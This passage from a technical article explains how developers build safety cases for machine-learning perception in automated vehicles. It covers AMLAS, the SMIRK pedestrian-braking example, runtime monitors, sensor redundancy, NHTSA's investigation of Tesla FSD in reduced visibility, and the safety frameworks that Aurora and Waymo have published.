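| 2. Requirements | Turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the network | Positions within 50 cm, whatever the pedestrian's size or pose |
| 3. Data | Decides what the training and test data must contain | Enough of the weather and light in the operational design domain |
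| 4. Learning | Trains candidate networks and selects one | A detector that seldom misses nearby pedestrians |
| 5. Verification | Checks the requirements on inputs outside the training data | Miss rates for each condition, and perhaps a robustness proof |
| 6. Deployment | Checks that the network still meets the vehicle's requirements once installed | Tests with the car's own camera, including faults |

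Robustness appears as a requirement in stage 2 and as evidence in stage 5. A developer who follows this order has to justify the size and type of change before running the verifier.

AMLAS also lets the developer return to earlier steps. If verification shows that the network fails in some condition, Paterson and colleagues suggest considering whether to modify the robustness requirements and then collecting more data. It is sensible to make a requirement stricter or more specific, but loosening it until the network passes would defeat its purpose, so an assessor should ask what new fact about the hazard justified each change.

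Their worked example, a traffic sign detector, shows that a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The detector can miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, or read a sign correctly but misjudge where it is, so that a car on the motorway stops for a sign meant only for vehicles taking the exit. These errors have different consequences, and a proof that the label stays the same addresses only some of them.

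### SMIRK, a complete published example

SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Researchers from industry and universities used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, and published the case with the software.

SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a single pedestrian crossing a straight rural road, in daylight and clear weather, in front of a car travelling at up to 70 km/h. Radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and when it predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. A poor reconstruction of the image suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK brakes only if YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian and the autoencoder does not flag an anomaly.

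The requirements follow from the task. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in four seconds, so SMIRK's detector must identify pedestrians within 80 m. The required accuracy is 93%. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector must also miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame, which is much stricter than the accuracy requirement. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians per frame and the misses are independent, about 4% of sequences contain two or more misses, four times the permitted share. Meeting the sequence requirement would take a miss rate of about 3.3% per frame. If each miss instead lasts for all five frames, the rate can't exceed 1%.

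In SMIRK's safety case, robustness means that the detector finds pedestrians regardless of their pose, size and appearance. The evidence consists of varied training data and separate tests on groups such as distant pedestrians, running pedestrians and children. The developers concluded that the component was safe in its domain without a norm-bounded proof, which is reasonable because none of the requirements concerned small changes to pixels.

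The anomaly detector mainly protects against unnecessary braking. If it rejects an image, SMIRK doesn't brake, so the detector could make a pedestrian in an unusual costume less safe. This can be acceptable in a driver-assistance system, where a person is still responsible for braking, but the shuttle has no driver, so an unfamiliar object ahead should be a reason to slow down.

All the images came from the simulator, so the safety case gives no evidence that the detector would work with a real camera. It also leaves out rain, darkness, groups of pedestrians and lens ageing. A developer would need new evidence for each of these to use SMIRK on a public road. Still, the example is useful because anyone can check every claim in it, and it shows how much work a safety case takes even for one pedestrian on an empty road.

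### Keeping the vehicle out of the condition

The simplest way to deal with wet nights is to run the shuttle at night only when the road is dry. This removes the last row of the risk table and makes dangerous misses about five times rarer, at one per 390,000 hours of driving.

The weak point is the boundary of the permitted conditions, because rain may start in the middle of a trip. The shuttle then has to detect it, find a safe place to stop and let its passengers out. If this leaves 5% of the earlier exposure to wet nights, the rate rises to one dangerous miss in about 320,000 hours, which is still much better than the original rate. A developer can reduce the exposure further by checking the weather radar before each trip.

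This works less well for conditions that appear suddenly. A vehicle can drive into a fog bank, a dust cloud or a lorry's spray within a second. Low sun also appears suddenly when a road bends, but it is predictable because the sun's position depends only on place and time. The operator can therefore list the streets and times at which the shuttle would face it. The list would not cover sunlight reflected from other directions by buildings, wet roads and other cars.

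A restriction also has to describe something the vehicle can measure. "No heavy rain" cannot be enforced until somebody defines it, for example as a limit in millimetres per hour, and shows that the detector works up to that limit. The developer then has less to prove about the detector, but must also prove that the rain is measured reliably.

### Testing each condition and reporting the worst

If the shuttle has to run on wet nights, the developer can test the detector in those conditions and report the result separately. The safety case should then use either the worst result among the conditions the shuttle will meet, or all the results weighted by how often each condition occurs, as in the risk table.

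Six kinds of weather, four kinds of light, five types of road and four types of clothing make 480 groups. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one group is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss, so testing every group would take about 1.44 million. Rare combinations such as fog at dusk are also the hardest to record.

When groups are small, chance can exaggerate the worst result or hide a real weakness. Suppose a developer tests 100 groups of 100 pedestrians each, and the true miss rate is 2% in every group. The worst group will typically show 6% or 7% by chance alone. But a detector that really misses 5% of pedestrians in some condition has about a 21% chance of finding all 30 in a test of 30. The developer should therefore give a confidence limit for each group and retest the groups that look worst with new data.

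Testing by condition also covers only the conditions that somebody has thought of. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, a method adapted from the analysis of chemical plants. Engineers describe each part of the vision process, from the light source to the software, and apply a fixed set of guide words to it. For example, applying "more" and "less" to light might lead them to consider glare and shadows. The method makes the list of conditions more systematic, but nobody can prove that the list is complete.

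### Monitoring and falling back

A runtime monitor may compare the camera image with the training data, measure contrast and sharpness, or check whether two outputs agree. If something is wrong, the vehicle slows down, stops or hands control to a driver. An argument that relies on the monitor needs at least three sub-claims:

- The monitor recognises the condition when it matters.
- It does so early enough.
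- The fallback is safe in that condition.

In 2020, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle, a monitor that raises an alarm when an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image poorly. In a driving simulator, it predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. If the shuttle had a monitor that caught 77% of the dangerous misses on wet nights in time, dangerous misses would fall to about one in 210,000 hours. (A simulator result wouldn't justify that figure on a real street.)

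A monitor must also avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose a camera is degraded for one minute in every 1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. Only about one alarm in 12 is genuine, and the shuttle stops unnecessarily about once every 100 minutes. Passengers would complain, and the developer would want to make the monitor less sensitive. A safety case should therefore record every change to the alarm threshold and how it affects the number of degraded conditions the monitor misses.

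Timing can rule out some designs. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes three seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 138 m to stop. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a stationary car ahead becomes visible too late for the driver to stop. The system therefore has to recognise the fog and alert the driver well before any obstacle comes into view.

A monitor for this purpose has to check whether the camera image is clear enough to show what is on the road. A robustness check on every frame would be a poor substitute, because the output "empty road" can be stable under small perturbations even when glare has hidden a pedestrian.

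### Adding a different sensor

Two sensors reduce the risk most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that on wet nights the camera and the lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.04% of cases.

But some causes of misses affect both sensors. A dark, soaked coat gives the camera little contrast and reflects little of the laser light. If a quarter of each sensor's misses have such a shared cause, both sensors miss the pedestrian in about 0.52% of cases, 13 times as often as if their misses were independent. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and call the shared fraction (here 0.25) the beta factor. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety case means assuming that the beta factor is zero.

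Apart from the weather, a shared power supply, clock or dirty windscreen can cause both sensors to fail. Their networks may also have learned from the same labels, which omit any pedestrians the labellers overlooked. To find such causes, the developer has to record both sensors together and count how often they fail on the same pedestrian, because testing each sensor separately doesn't measure this.

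The miss rate also depends on how the software combines the sensors. SMIRK brakes only when both the radar and the camera detector pick up a pedestrian. If each independently missed 2% of pedestrians, SMIRK would miss about 4%, twice as many as either sensor alone. Requiring both sensors does reduce false alarms. If the software braked whenever either sensor reported a pedestrian, misses would become rare, but it would brake for the false alarms of both sensors.

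Radar complements a camera well because fog, dust and glare affect it much less. However, its angular resolution is coarse, and pedestrians return weak echoes. Many driver-assistance systems also filter out radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and signs would otherwise cause constant false alarms. In thick fog, the software may therefore ignore a stopped car that the radar has detected.

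### Tesla's monitor under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras couldn't see well enough. The safety argument for such a design resembles the monitor argument above: the software recognises the poor visibility, the alert comes in time, and the driver takes over. (This is a reconstruction, not a published Tesla safety case.)

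The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is now testing this argument against crashes. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to its closing document, which has the same title.

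In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These findings are defeaters for the first two steps of the argument, recognition and timing. NHTSA also questions the third step in a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

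Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

This one-in-three figure is not a detection rate, because the nine crashes leave out every time the monitor warned a driver who then slowed down. NHTSA also thinks the count may be missing crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. To calculate a rate, the agency would need to know how often cars using FSD entered fog or glare and what the monitor did each time.

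An assessor could ask many of the questions in the July letter about any monitor. NHTSA asks which visibility conditions the system can and cannot recognise. It asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and between recognition and the alert. For two versions of the monitor, it asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, the alarm thresholds, and the number of fog, glare and dust images in the training and test data. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

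The letter excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear. Ordinary rain and darkness don't automatically count as reduced visibility, because windscreen wipers and headlights may deal with them. The investigation therefore won't provide a general measure of how well FSD works on wet nights.

Two of NHTSA's questions concern changes that may have weakened the alerts. In 2024, an update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of how well drivers responded afterwards. It also asks about changes meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real problems.

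NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. To find out, someone would have to work out what a radar would have detected in each crash and whether the software would have acted on it.

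The letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether the post matches what the system can do. A monitor argument is based on the assumption that the system can't handle some conditions. Drivers who believe it can handle all of them are less likely to be ready when an alert comes.

The findings are preliminary, and the letter still uses the term "alleged defect". Transport Topics reported in March 2026 that an engineering analysis could give NHTSA the basis to seek a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. The analysis was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported on a crash in California on 13 October. A Tesla had driven into a closed section of motorway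 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was active.

That crash may have had nothing to do with visibility, but if the driver was asleep, as he said, a visibility alert could have helped only if it woke him. The safety of the fallback therefore also depends on the monitor that watches the driver. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces November 2026 release notes that describe this monitor as less strict in higher-speed driver profiles. A safety case that relied on an attentive driver would need new evidence after such a change, even if the detector and the visibility monitor stayed the same.

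### What driverless developers publish

Companies that operate vehicles without a driver can't use one as the fallback. Some of them have published how they structure their safety cases. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published its framework as a tree of claims, with the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe at the top. Salay and colleagues criticise the framework for staying at a high level. One of its most detailed claims is that the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety-critical design, and the framework contains no claims about individual components such as a detector.

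An outsider can't learn from the framework how well Aurora's trucks detect pedestrians in fog, but the company's operations show how a developer can widen an operating domain step by step. Aurora began driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, by day and in good weather, and added night driving a few months later. Each extension needs new evidence only for the conditions it adds, provided the software hasn't changed.

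Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's hardware and software, those from its driving behaviour, and those that arise in daily operation (*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò and colleagues, 2023). In 2025, the company also published the kinds of criteria it checks before releasing a new version. Outsiders can see what Waymo evaluates, but not most of the evidence or the miss rates of its perception networks in each kind of weather.

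Waymo publishes much more about crashes. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that, in 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than a benchmark for human drivers. This is stronger evidence of safety than any robustness certificate, because it covers the whole vehicle in every condition the cars encountered. But the cars drove those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, so the average can't support a claim about winter driving in Chicago.

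### Driving models without a separate detector

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for conventional machine learning with labelled data, and say it is not mainly intended for generative models such as large language models. ISCaP requires a perception task with a correct output for every frame. Some newer driving systems fit neither method well. For example, an end-to-end model may have no separate detector to test. Teslarati reports that Tesla describes version 15 of FSD as an end-to-end driving network.

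The developer can still start from the hazard, but has to state the requirement as behaviour. For the shuttle, the requirement might be to begin braking within 0.7 seconds of a pedestrian stepping out. Engineers can then test the model under each condition separately, in a simulator or on a track. They can also remove the pedestrian from a recorded scene and check whether the braking command disappears. If the model still brakes, it was reacting to something other than the pedestrian.

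Behavioural tests give fewer clues about why a failure happened. If the shuttle brakes late on a wet night, the model may have missed the pedestrian, misjudged the distance, or detected the pedestrian but produced the wrong driving command. Each cause needs a different remedy. Some developers train the model to output detected objects as well, which helps with diagnosis but doesn't prove that the driving commands depend on those objects.

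Vision-language driving models can also write reasons for their actions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, introduced in 2025, produces a short explanation along with the planned path. Its developers reported that further training made the explanations and actions 37% more consistent, so the two did not always match before. An explanation such as "slowing for a pedestrian" is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected one, and a safety case would need measurements of how often such an explanation is true and the car slows down.

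Nvidia's driving software runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety system, which can act as a guardrail. The older methods can be applied to the conventional system, since engineers can specify and test its components. The developer then has to show that the software switches to the conventional system early enough, and that glare on a shared camera doesn't disable both systems.
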